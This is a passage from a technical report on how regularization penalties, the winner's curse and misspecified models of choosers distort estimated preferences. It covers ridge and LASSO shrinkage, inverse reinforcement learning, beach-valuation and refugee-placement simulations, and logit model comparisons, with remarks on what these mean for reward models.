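The problem barely shows in the average prediction error. Suppose the ratings contain noise with a variance of 1. Shrinkage then raises the average squared error from 1.00 to 1.06 on new pairs in the same proportions, but from 1.00 to 2.78 on the few pairs that differ in access.

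The effect is stronger in a logit, since a choice between two journeys carries less information than a rating. Early stopping can also have a stronger effect. If an analyst starts both weights at zero, runs gradient descent in small steps, and stops when the fare weight reaches 0.94, the access weight is only 0.18.

| Method | Fare (true weight 1) | Access (true weight 2) | Value of access |
|---|---|---|---|
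| Ridge regression, λ = 60 | 0.94 | 0.67 | $0.71 |
| Logit, λ = 60 | 0.76 | 0.17 | $0.22 |
| Linear regression, stopped early | 0.94 | 0.18 | $0.19 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 60, attributes rescaled | 0.94 | 1.88 | $2.00 |

The early-stopping row matters for reward models because developers usually train them on the data only once. If the answers differ in length in most comparisons, but differ in whether they warn of a dangerous drug interaction in only a few, a short training run will learn the preference for length first. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight reduce the difference in how quickly the model learns the two preferences.

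The standard remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to divide each attribute by its standard deviation before fitting. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the effect on attributes that are either present or absent. If a share q of n observations has the attribute, ridge regression without rescaling multiplies the true weight by nq(1 − q) / (nq(1 − q) + λ), which approaches zero as the attribute becomes very rare or nearly universal. After rescaling, every weight shrinks by the same factor, n / (n + λ), so the ratios between weights are correct on average. Rescaling also makes the estimates noisier. In the travel example, the variance of the access weight is about eight times as large as under the plain penalty.

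The right rescaling depends on the penalty. Larsson and Wallin show that for an L1 penalty the analyst has to divide by the variance instead. For a mixture of the two penalties, no rescaling of this kind works, and the analyst must give each attribute its own penalty strength.

Larsson and Wallin's formulas assume a linear model and uncorrelated attributes. Survey designers can keep attributes nearly uncorrelated because they choose which options to show, but the features inside a reward model are heavily correlated. In simulations with an L1 penalty, Larsson and Wallin found that correlation did not remove the effect. They generated 500 observations of 1,000 attributes, of which 20 had a true weight of 1. The most lopsided of the 20 was present in 99% of observations, and without rescaling its estimated weight was always zero.

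A preference for one attribute that depends on another, such as wanting a seat only on a long ride, is harder still. Analysts represent it by the product of the two attributes and commonly standardize that product like any other column. Larsson and Wallin found that standardizing it shrinks its weight too much unless the yes-or-no attribute is present in about half the cases.

### When the same penalty lowers total error

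So far the calculations have left out sampling noise, which is the reason to use a penalty at all. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) splits the expected squared error of the ridge weights into squared bias and variance. For a single weight in the travel example, with noise of variance σ², the two parts add up to

expected squared error = (λ²w² + nσ²) / (n + λ)²

Without a penalty, the error is σ²/n. The error is lowest at λ = σ²/w², so the best penalty is larger when ratings are noisier or tastes are weaker. With a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 1 for fares and 0.25 for access, so a penalty of 60 is far too strong for both.

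*High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) cites Hoerl and Kennard's 1970 proof that there is always a positive penalty strength that gives a lower total squared error in the weights than no penalty. The best strength depends on the true weights, which the analyst does not know, so analysts usually choose the strength that best predicts new observations.

A penalty can reduce the total error in the weights while making their order of importance less reliable. Suppose the noise variance is 100, so fares and access together explain only about 1% of the variation in ratings. A penalty of 60 then reduces the total squared error of the two weights from 3.44 to 2.25. But if the noise is normal, access ranks above fares in 71% of samples without the penalty and in only 35% with it. Predictions for new pairs are best with a penalty of about 29, which gives average weights of 0.97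 and 1.02. An analyst who tunes the penalty for prediction would conclude that access is worth about a dollar, half its true value.

### Accurate on past data, wrong where the optimizer looks

When attributes are correlated, a penalty can also move weight from one attribute to another. This matters most when someone optimizes the fitted function.

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value is overestimated, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The usual remedy is to split the data, choose with a model fitted to one part, and evaluate the choice with a model fitted to the other, so that the second model does not share the first one's chance errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this remedy can fail when the errors come from a simplification, because both models then make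 the same errors. The problem may be widespread. They found 55 papers from a decade of *Management Science* that optimized a decision with a model estimated from data and reported an improvement, and 53 of them calculated the improvement from a fitted model.

The first construction by Bastani and colleagues uses a hard constraint. Suppose people's liking for a drink rises linearly with its sweetness, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to 0.99 and then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over the scale, fits a straight line through zero. The line explains 96% of the variation in liking. But it never turns down, so the optimizer chooses a sweetness of 1, where the predicted liking is 99.5% of the maximum and the true liking is zero. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but argue that real problems with many attributes give an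 optimizer far more opportunities to find errors of this kind.

The second construction applies a ridge penalty to a model that could represent the truth. An agency sends refugees to town A or town B. Each refugee has a score x, which averages zero, and the outcome is b × x plus noise in both towns, so nobody gains from being in one town rather than the other. The model has a term for being in B, a term for the score, and an interaction term that equals the score in B and zero in A. The interaction term lets the score's effect differ between the towns, but its true weight is zero.

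In the past nearly everyone went to B, so the score and the interaction are almost identical in the data. The records therefore determine the sum of the two weights, which is b, but barely constrain how it is split between them. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the split is even, so it gives each term a weight of b/2. The fitted model then predicts b × x in town B and half of that in town A. For people with negative scores, A appears to halve their disadvantage, so the optimizer sends them there. The predicted average gain is b / (2√(2π)), or about 0.20b, but the true gain is zero.

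The effect appears even with moderate numbers. With 10,000 past placements, 100 of them in A, and a penalty of 100, the weights are about 0.67b and 0.33b. The resulting errors are only about 0.1% of the variation that the score explains, yet the model predicts a gain of 0.13b from the new placements. Refitting the model on fresh data would give nearly the same prediction. Without the penalty, the interaction weight would be zero on average, and splitting the data would remove the bias. An L1 penalty would also do better here because it would put weight only on the score.

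The formal result guarantees more than this calculation but requires stricter conditions. It assumes that past placements are random, that the model family contains the true model, and that separate samples are used for choosing and judging. As the sample grows, the share of people sent to A must shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and the penalty per observation must shrink more slowly. The prediction error then goes to zero while the false gain stays above b / (3√(2π)), or about 0.13b. The constants in the proof are loose, so at 95% confidence they guarantee a positive bias only with more than ten million observations. If the share sent to A stayed fixed while the penalty per observation went to zero, the bias would disappear.

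A penalty can also make the predicted gain too small. Suppose the interaction is real and accounts for the whole effect, so the score matters only in B. The past data would look almost the same, and ridge regression would again split the weight in half. The optimizer would make the same placements and the model would again predict a gain of 0.20b, but the true gain would be 0.40b. When the data are thin, whether the predicted gain is too large or too small depends on facts that the data do not contain.

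Refugee placement has provided evidence on both sides. Bastani and colleagues simulated 33,000 past placements across 43 towns. In the simulation, personal traits and towns affected employment separately, so no reassignment could raise total employment. A method based on boosted decision trees, which an earlier study had used on real refugees, still estimated gains of around 60%. The simulation does not isolate the effect of regularization. Bastani and colleagues attribute the size of this bias mainly to the instability of the trees. An L1-penalized logit had a smaller bias, which they suspect came from misspecification.

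Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), the group that had proposed the method, replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with real records from an American resettlement agency. They used inverse probability weighting, which counts only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those in rarely used places. It relies on observed outcomes rather than a fitted model of employment. For the original data, the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%, and the weighting estimate was 14.2 points. In a second set-up with newer data, the model predicted a gain of 8.4 points and the weighting estimate was 4.3.

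Bansak and colleagues find no sign of a winner's curse and suggest that regularization may have flattened the predictions, so that the model understated the gains. The case of the real interaction shows that this is possible. But the 95% intervals for the two weighting estimates run from −0.4 to 28.8 points and from −7.0 to 15.7, so the model could have seriously exaggerated the gains or seriously understated them. Most of their other estimates, some of which combine the weighting with a model, were statistically significant.

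Reward models meet several of the conditions for this kind of error. Their features are correlated, and training moves the language model towards responses that were rare in the comparison data. The KL penalty limits that movement, and Bastani and colleagues list such penalties as a promising remedy. Developers can also ask people to compare the trained model's answers, which checks real outcomes instead of relying on the reward model.

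### Small errors in the model of the chooser

In the ridge examples, the analyst correctly modelled how utility turns into behaviour, apart from random noise. But people also err systematically. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions over a series of decisions, have studied what happens when the analyst's model of the chooser is wrong. The usual model, noisy rationality, is a logit in which the utility of an action is its long-run value.

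Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem holds for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance above zero. There is always a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than the tolerance in every situation, measured by KL divergence, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The distance can be at least half the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards. The paper states a larger bound, but its construction cannot reach that bound if the inferred reward lies in the middle of the range. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to an unlucky sample.

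In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means they value low numbers, and θ near 1 means they value high ones. The real person behaves exactly as the model assumes, except that if their θ is almost 0, they enormously overvalue a tiny sliver of numbers next to 1. The analyst sees them choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0. The divergence between person and model remains tiny because the sliver is so narrow.

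This person overvalues a narrow range of actions that happens to include the recorded one, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The construction also relies on continuous actions. An annotator who chooses between two responses has no such range to overvalue, so the theorem does not carry over directly to reward models.

The encouraging theorem gives a bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between person and model

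Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the reward parameters move away from their best values. With unlimited data, the definition of c implies that the true reward fits the data worse than the inferred one by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. This difference in fit cannot exceed the KL divergence, because no model fits behaviour better than the process that generated it. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

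The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the error requires a model of the person with a quarter of the divergence. If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the error to 0.2. The bound is again weakest for attributes that seldom vary. If the travellers had made choices instead of giving ratings, c for step-free access would be at most 0.008, averaged over all 930 pairs. A divergence of 0.01 would then allow an error of about 1.6 in a weight whose true value is 2.

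The theorem requires c to be positive for both the person and the model, a condition known as strong log-concavity. A logit with a linear utility function satisfies it on average if the weights are bounded and the data vary in every attribute independently. Neural networks do not satisfy it in general. Hong and colleagues also give a small navigation problem where a sensible person violates it. Going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so the person's probability of going up falls and then rises again as the parameter increases. The theorem also assumes that the data identify a single reward.

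They derive further bounds for specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, but these can be too loose to rule anything out. In their grid-navigation tasks, the bound on the divergence exceeds 1,000 when a person discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step and the model assumes 0.98.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell without sudden jumps as the model came closer to the players. This was an easy case because the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad.

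However, ordinary biases can be large errors, and the bound then offers little protection. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. Treating these people as noisily rational could produce worse beliefs about their rewards than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength, worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

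An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. An observer who assumes that the shopper also saw the larger, cheaper pack will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one.

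Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss from this type of error is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and if each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. Each case in which the mistake does harm is then matched by one in which it helps by the same amount. The shopper doesn't meet the first condition, because they would have bought the cheaper pack if they had seen it.

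### Why the simplest explanation does not identify what people want

The bound from Hong and colleagues helps an analyst whose model of the chooser is already roughly right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an analyst cannot get such a model by considering every combination of goals and ways of pursuing them and keeping the simplest one that matches the chooser's behaviour.

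They describe a person by a pair: a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person if applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour. They assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour from it. Relying on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they add that whatever the analyst does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

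To bring in simplicity, they measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity, and it is the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. Three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, turn out to be about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Take someone who eats cake every afternoon:

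| Planner | Reward | Reading of the cake eater |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and eats cake by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always errs |

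A short program can compute the person's behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Another short program can build each of the three absurd pairs from the behaviour, so none of them is much more complex than the behaviour. The three absurd pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity for a compatible pair.

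A similar argument applies to the sensible explanation, whatever it is. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program's length changes only slightly. But the person now appears to want the opposite of everything they really want.

The proofs cover any programming language in which a short program can express the few operations involved. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, which would mean that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. They point out that a realistic account of human bias would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree with each other, and with their own earlier judgments, about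 which choices are rational.

The proof treats two pairs as "about as simple" if their program lengths differ by no more than a modest constant. This is a weakness because the standard way of turning program length into a probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as likely as another. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than its negative, simplicity would strongly favor the sensible pair. The theorem does not exclude this, though it gives no reason to expect it.

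Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the problem remains when the measure also counts computing time. Favouring only simple rewards leads to the cake eater who wants nothing, and favouring only simple planners leads to the one who never errs. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow other bad explanations that divide the complexity differently.

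They reply that the analyst has to add normative assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observed behaviour can establish. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives and errors. In a logit, the analyst assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not. If the analyst instead multiplies every utility by −1 and assumes that people tend to choose the worse option, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. Economists and AI developers rule out that interpretation before they see any data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a penalized logit gives wrong answers, because the penalty in that model applies to the utilities after the analyst has fixed the planner.

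Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and the call alone doesn't show which. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If she judges Bob's hand from his confident manner and calls when her own chance seems low, she wants to please him. Identifying her decision procedure requires knowing what its internal quantities stand for, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

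Another option is to start with noisy rationality and learn the biases from behaviour across many tasks. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried this and concluded that it is hard without prior knowledge of the biases.

The same ambiguity arises in reward modeling when an annotator prefers a flattering answer that contains a false statement. The annotator may like flattery or may have missed the error, and a reward model fitted to the comparison learns a preference for that answer either way. A developer could let annotators check the facts and choose again. Treating the second choice as the better guide to what they want is still a normative assumption, although few people would dispute it.

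## Simulations in which the wrong utility model is fitted to known preferences

Analysts cannot observe how much visitors value a cleaner beach, so they can compare two fitted utility functions with each other but not with the visitors' true preferences. Researchers use Monte Carlo simulations to get around this problem. They choose a utility function, compute what each person in a simulated population would pick, and fit several models to those choices, some with the correct form and some with the wrong one. They then compare the estimates with the values they started from.

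For each choice, the computer draws the random terms and records the option with the highest total utility. One simulated survey could mislead by chance, so researchers usually repeat this 1,000 times with new random draws. The models in this section are fitted without a regularization penalty, so their bias comes mainly from hard constraints, such as assuming that a curved preference is a straight line or that everyone has the same tastes.

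### A straight line through a curved preference

Torres, Hanley and Riera (2010), in *How wrong can you be?*, based their simulation on a survey of beach visitors at Santa Ponça Bay in Mallorca. Each of 600 simulated people made six choices between two altered versions of the beach and its present state. The options differed in water pollution, two other environmental attributes and a cost in euros. The pollution level was 6 (the present state), 4 or 2. In some simulations utility fell with pollution in a straight line. In others it followed a slight curve, a strong curve or a series of steps.

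The researchers fitted three logit models to each population: one with a straight line for pollution, one with a quadratic curve, and one with a separate value for each level. The table shows the straight-line model's average error in estimating willingness to pay.

| True effect of pollution | True value of going from 6 to 2 | Error, 6 to 2 | Error, 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | €10.50 | 0% | 0% |
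| Slight curve | €6.00 | −2% | +17% |
| Strong curve | €7.50 | −7% | +180% |
| Steps | €10.60 | −1% | +5% |

The other two models were off by less than 0.2% in every case.

In the strongly curved case, the first half of the clean-up is worth €1.25 and the second half €6.25. The straight line puts each half at about €3.50. This is close to the correct total, but it overstates the first half by 180% and understates the second by 44%.

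An error of this kind can change a decision. Suppose the half clean-up costs €2 per visitor and the full one €6. The straight-line model predicts a net gain per visitor of €1.50 from the half clean-up and €1.00 from the full one, so a council that relied on it would choose the half clean-up. That choice would actually lose €0.75 per visitor, while the full clean-up would gain €1.50.

Fitting a curve where none is needed adds little error by comparison. When the true effect was a straight line, the quadratic model was still right on average, but its estimates varied more from survey to survey. Its typical error for the half clean-up was 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for the straight-line model. Torres and colleagues therefore recommend a quadratic curve or separate values for each level when the true shape is unknown, and note that straight lines remain very common in published work.

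An earlier version of the same study, *The implications of incorrect utility function specification for welfare measurement* (Torres, Hanley and Riera, 2009), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers simulated 240 people and varied the number of pollution levels in the survey. With two levels, all three models gave the same estimate whatever the true shape of the utility function, and the researchers saw no real justification for using more levels or a model more complex than a straight line.

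The result is correct, but it follows from the design. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a survey that shows only levels 2 and 6 can't reveal a curve, and an analyst who values only the change from 6 to 2 doesn't need to know the curve. But the line can misvalue the levels in between. For the strongly curved preference above, a line fitted to such a survey would value the half clean-up at €3.75, three times its true value. The 2010 version left out the two-level results because they identify only a single jump in utility.

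The same reasoning qualifies the later advice, because a quadratic curve can pass through any three points and a three-level survey can't show where it fits badly either. The 2009 version also included a five-level survey. In that survey, when the true effect came in steps, the straight line undervalued the change from 6 to 2 by 20% and the quadratic curve by 6%, while separate values for each level were off by less than 1%.

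All these models add up the separate effects of the attributes. In another test, the 2010 study made the harm from pollution depend on a second attribute, which in the Mallorcan survey was the length of the algal bloom. In one version, the same clean-up was worth €3.91 if the bloom lasted eight weeks, €3.11 if it lasted six and €1.78 if it lasted three. The straight-line model put it at about €3.41 each time, so the error ran from −13% to +91%. Adding a curve for pollution didn't help, because the curve was the same for every length of bloom.

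### People who hardly mind paying

Willingness to pay has the price coefficient in the denominator, so mistakes about price affect the value of everything else. The simulations so far gave everyone the same price coefficient. Torres and colleagues next let it vary across people according to a lognormal distribution, which has only positive values and a long upper tail. With a linear effect of pollution, the average willingness to pay for the full clean-up rose from €10.50 to about €14, because people who hardly mind paying would give a great deal for clean water.

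A mixed logit with the correct lognormal distribution underestimated this average by 1.5%, and a logit with one price coefficient for everyone underestimated it by 5.7%. A mixed logit with a triangular distribution overestimated it by 11%, so using the wrong distribution of price coefficients caused a larger error here than assuming that everyone had the same one.

Torres and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming a constant price coefficient magnifies mistakes about functional form, in some cases by a factor of 3.5. Their figures look more like two errors added together. With the strongly curved preference and the correct price distribution, the straight line was off by 8.7% and the quadratic curve by 1.3%, about 7 percentage points apart. With a constant price coefficient, the errors were 11.0% and 5.9%, about 5 points apart, so the choice between the two models mattered slightly less.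 The errors can also cancel. The straight line was off by only 3% when combined with the triangular distribution, which pushed the estimate up.

For the half clean-up, treating price incorrectly caused a larger error. A model with the correct curve but a constant price coefficient undervalued this clean-up by 39%.

The study then added a second source of variation that spread the price coefficients much more widely, and the true average value of the full clean-up rose to about €39. The logit with a constant price coefficient now underestimated this value by about half, whatever shape it used for pollution. The lognormal mixed logit was off by 4% to 8%, while the triangular mixed logit had errors ranging from −265% to +108%. In one case, its quadratic and level-by-level versions, which are equivalent with three pollution levels, had errors of −265% and +6%. This is probably because a few surveys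 produced price coefficients close to zero, and dividing by them gave enormous values that dominated the average. An analyst with a single survey could not tell whether it was one of these.

Fitting the wrong model distorts predicted choices much less than valuations, because predicting choices involves no division. *Comparing the Conditional Logit Estimates and True Parameters under Preference Heterogeneity* (2023) illustrates this with a choice between a brand-name heartburn medicine, a generic one and no medicine. In each simulated survey, 200 people made 25 choices each. Their tastes followed normal distributions whose variances and correlations varied between simulations, but the researchers fitted only a plain logit, which ignores differences in taste. The logit's choice probabilities were always within 8 percentage points of the true ones, but its estimates of willingness to pay were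 off by up to 20%.

The average medicine coefficient and the average price coefficient were the same size, so their ratio was 1. But the average of the individual ratios was about 1.2 when the two coefficients varied independently, and between 1.01 and 1.34 when they were correlated. An analyst who fits one utility function estimates something close to the ratio of the averages, and so tends to undervalue the medicine. The exact size of this error should be treated with some caution, because a few people can greatly change the "true" average. With a variance of 0.15, the value used in the simulations with correlated tastes, about one person in 200 prefers higher prices, and anyone whose price coefficient is near zero has an almost unlimited willingness to pay.

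### Continuous tastes or a few types

The next two studies measure the harm done by choosing the wrong description of how people differ. Torres, Hanley and Colombo (2011), in *Incorrectly accounting for taste heterogeneity in choice experiments*, again used the Mallorcan beach as their setting, with 240 simulated people and 1,440 choices. In one population, the coefficients for two attributes followed lognormal distributions. The other had two latent classes, one of which cared much more about the state of the beach. The researchers fitted a plain logit, two mixed logits and a latent class model to both populations, and compared each person's estimated willingness to pay for an improved beach with the true figure.

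The plain logit had an average error of 21% to 34%, depending on the population and the size of the improvement. The average error was 3% to 11% for models that assumed the wrong kind of variation in tastes, such as a latent class model fitted to people whose tastes varied continuously, and 1% to 6% for models that assumed the right kind.

Part of the reported error arises because the plain logit misses the spread of tastes, so these figures do not mean that it overstated average willingness to pay by a fifth or a third. Suppose one person would pay €10 and another €20, and the model puts both at €15. The model gets the average right, but its errors are +50% and −25%, which average +12.5%.

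*Incorrectly accounting for preference heterogeneity in choice experiments* (Torres, Colombo and Hanley, 2014), a later version, reports squared errors, which measure how far the estimates are off for each person, whether too high or too low. The table shows their square roots, which give the typical error per person.

| Fitted model | Lognormal tastes, medium spread | Lognormal tastes, wide spread | Two classes |
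|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal mixed logit | 19% | 22% | 33% |
| Triangular mixed logit | 19% | 64% | 32% |
| Latent class, two types | 24% | 28% | 16% |
| Plain logit | 38% | 63% | 65% |

Even the correct model had a typical error of 16% to 22%, because six choices give limited information about each person. The plain logit's error was two to four times as large, but the gap was smaller when people differed less. With a narrow lognormal spread, its typical error was 27%, against 18% for the correct model.

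The triangular mixed logit shows that a flexible model can perform poorly if it assumes the wrong distribution of tastes. It matched the correct model when tastes varied moderately but did slightly worse than the plain logit when they varied widely. An analyst who tested it only on the population with moderate variation would have concluded that the choice of distribution did not matter.

The 2011 version calls the lognormal mixed logit the best bet, whereas the 2014 version recommends latent classes. Between versions, the researchers changed the two-class population and also their emphasis. In 2011 the mixed logit did better on average error, but latent classes already did better on squared error.

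The latent class model's advantage may not be general. Torres and colleagues report that they tried several sets of coefficients and class sizes for the two-class population and kept those on which the latent class model performed best. With some other class sizes, the model produced no estimates. It could also use age, education and membership of an environmental organization, which determined each person's class, while the mixed logit did not have this information. But these facts don't explain why two classes also did fairly well when tastes were lognormal. The researchers attribute this to each person's estimate being an average of the two classes, weighted by the probability of belonging to each, so that two classes can produce a nearly continuous range of valuations.

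### When the right model loses to a simpler one

Martínez-Cruz (2013), in *Implications of Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Analysis*, used a different design and found the same strength in latent classes. In the simulations, 2,000 people decided twice whether to stay at home or visit one of two natural parks, which differed in travel cost and quality. Tastes fell into three classes in one population, followed correlated normal distributions in another, and followed independent normal distributions in the third. All three populations had the same average tastes and variances, so neither could explain differences in the results.

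The plain logit misestimated the value of a 25% improvement in one park by 11% to 19%, while a latent class model with three types misestimated it by 2% to 4%. The latent class model was more accurate than the correct mixed logit when tastes were continuous. Its error was 3%, compared with 6% for the mixed logit, when tastes were correlated, and 4%, compared with 11%, when they were independent. This may be because two choices per person provide too little information to estimate a continuous distribution well.

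The mixed logits also had very wide confidence intervals, which may explain why published valuations from plain logits seldom differ significantly from those of more complex models. Martínez-Cruz found this in 204 pairs of valuations from 20 studies, where the plain logit's valuations were on average only 4% to 9% lower. In the simulations, the plain logit's estimates were wrong but still lay inside the mixed logit's intervals. A test that finds no significant difference may therefore show only that the complex model is imprecise, not that differences between people hardly matter for valuations. The wide intervals also weaken the dissertation's conclusion that mixed logits are unbiased. It counts an estimate as unbiased if its 95% interval contains the true value, and a wide interval can easily do so even if the estimate is biased.

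A second experiment looked at the number of classes. The true population had six, and in one of them people hardly minded travel costs at all. Martínez-Cruz fitted models with one to six classes, again with 2,000 people making two choices each, and measured the average error in three valuations. For two of them, the results were:

| Classes in the model | Value of a 25% improvement | Value of keeping a park open |
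|---|---|---|
| One (plain logit) | 93% | 8% |
| Two | 86% | 2% |
| Three | 84% | 1% |
| Four | 92% | 27% |
| Five | 249% | 32% |
| Six (correct) | 123% | 16% |

The five-class model, which has only one class fewer than the true model, did worst on both. The correct model also did worse than the plain logit on both. The models with two or three classes estimated the value of keeping a park open almost exactly.

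The cause is again a price coefficient near zero. In the class that hardly responds to price, a unit of quality is worth 80 units of money, compared with at most 4.3 in any other class. This class is a tenth of the population but accounts for about 86% of the average value of quality. Models with few classes blend it with others and miss most of that value. According to Martínez-Cruz, the five-class model merges it with another class, and so assigns an extreme valuation to too many people. The six-class model can represent it, but sometimes estimates its price coefficient as positive, which makes its very large value of quality negative.

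The errors reported for the third valuation, the value of a marginal improvement in quality, follow the same order, at 230% with one class, 626% with five and 308% with six. These percentages seem too large, because the plain logit's estimate lay below the true value, and a positive estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. In both experiments the errors for marginal improvements are at least 2.3 times those for the 25% improvement, so the first experiment's errors for marginal improvements, 28% to 50% for the plain logit, may also be too large.

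Many analysts would also have chosen the five-class model. Martínez-Cruz reviewed 24 applications and found that in about 40% of them, researchers relied mainly on their own judgment to choose the number of classes. They often rejected models in which one class was very small or had a price coefficient indistinguishable from zero. These rules are sensible ways to keep a model simple, but in this population they would have reduced six classes to five by removing the people who most affect the average.

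### Sorting people into segments

Marketers often care more about which customers belong to the same segment than about average valuations. Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin (2025), in *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit*, tested how accurately three models recover these segments: a mixed logit, a latent class model, and a combination of the two in which tastes also vary within each class. The usual latent class model did best only when the population had two segments.

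When preferences were more varied, grouping people by their individual coefficients worked better than using the predicted classes. An analyst can estimate these coefficients by combining the fitted population with each person's own choices. Take the two camps from the start of this report, one preferring A to B by a utility gap of 2 and the other preferring B by the same gap. Someone who picks A twice and B once has an 88% probability of belonging to the first camp. The usual method assigns this person to the first camp, with a gap of 2. The individual estimate weights both camps by their probabilities and gives 1.5. Someone who picked A all three times would get an individual estimate of nearly 2, but the same predicted class as the first person.

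Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin obtained this improvement from the same latent class and combined models that produced the less accurate classes. Some of the distortion in segments therefore comes from assigning each person to a single type after fitting the model, and an analyst can avoid it even with a simple model of the population.

### Where the invented preferences come from

A simulation measures the error for a population that the researchers invented, and it cannot establish how closely real people resemble that population. Torres and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but reply that analysts of real data also have to make assumptions about preferences, and that a simulation at least shows how much error a wrong assumption would cause.

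The reply is fair, but the simulated people are unusually easy to model. They weigh every attribute in each choice, their tastes stay fixed during the survey, and their random terms follow exactly the distribution that the logit assumes. The analyst also always knows all the relevant attributes. Torres and colleagues suggest studying people who ignore some attributes in future work. Such departures could make the errors larger, but they may not, because two mistakes sometimes cancelled each other out even in these simulations.

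The results depend heavily on how much the researchers assumed people differ. They took the spread of tastes and the sizes of the classes partly from earlier studies of real choices. Those studies had fitted mixed logits and latent class models, so any distortion in their estimates carries over into the simulated population. The largest errors reported here would be rare if few real people are nearly indifferent to price, but if many are, a plain logit could miss half of an average valuation while predicting most choices fairly well.

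## Simulations and applications in which the strength of the penalty varies

In the simulations above, hard constraints caused most of the bias. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and varied the strength of the penalty, using simulated populations and real choices. Their results are the most direct evidence of how a penalty affects estimated preferences.

### A population built from a grid of types

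A mixed logit can go wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong shape for the distribution of tastes, as the triangular distribution showed for the beach visitors. In 2011 the economist Jeremy Fox and three co-authors proposed a method that doesn't require the analyst to assume a shape.

The analyst first draws up a grid, a list of types of person, each with fixed coefficients. For example, combining 17 possible price coefficients with 17 possible time coefficients gives 289 types. The analyst then uses the logit formula to calculate the probability that each type would pick each option in the data, and uses least squares to choose the population shares that bring the average of these probabilities closest to the real choices, with the chosen option counted as 1 and the others as 0. No share may be negative, and the shares must add up to one. A computer can solve this quickly because only the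 shares are unknown, and a fine enough grid can approximate a distribution of any shape.

In practice the method gives weight to very few types. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Random Coefficients Model* (Heiss, Hetzenecker and Osterhaus, 2019) lists earlier applications that kept 53 of 8,626 types of broadband customer, 194 of 83,251 grid points for Chilean pension savers, and no more than 5 of 10,001 for firms facing pollution rules.

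They trace this to the rule that the shares add up to one. The last share is whatever the others leave over, so the others must be non-negative and add up to at most one. This caps the sum of their absolute values, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty. The method is therefore a non-negative LASSO (a regression with an L1 penalty and no negative weights), and the rule fixes the strength of the penalty without anyone choosing it. Like any LASSO, it sets many weights to exactly zero.

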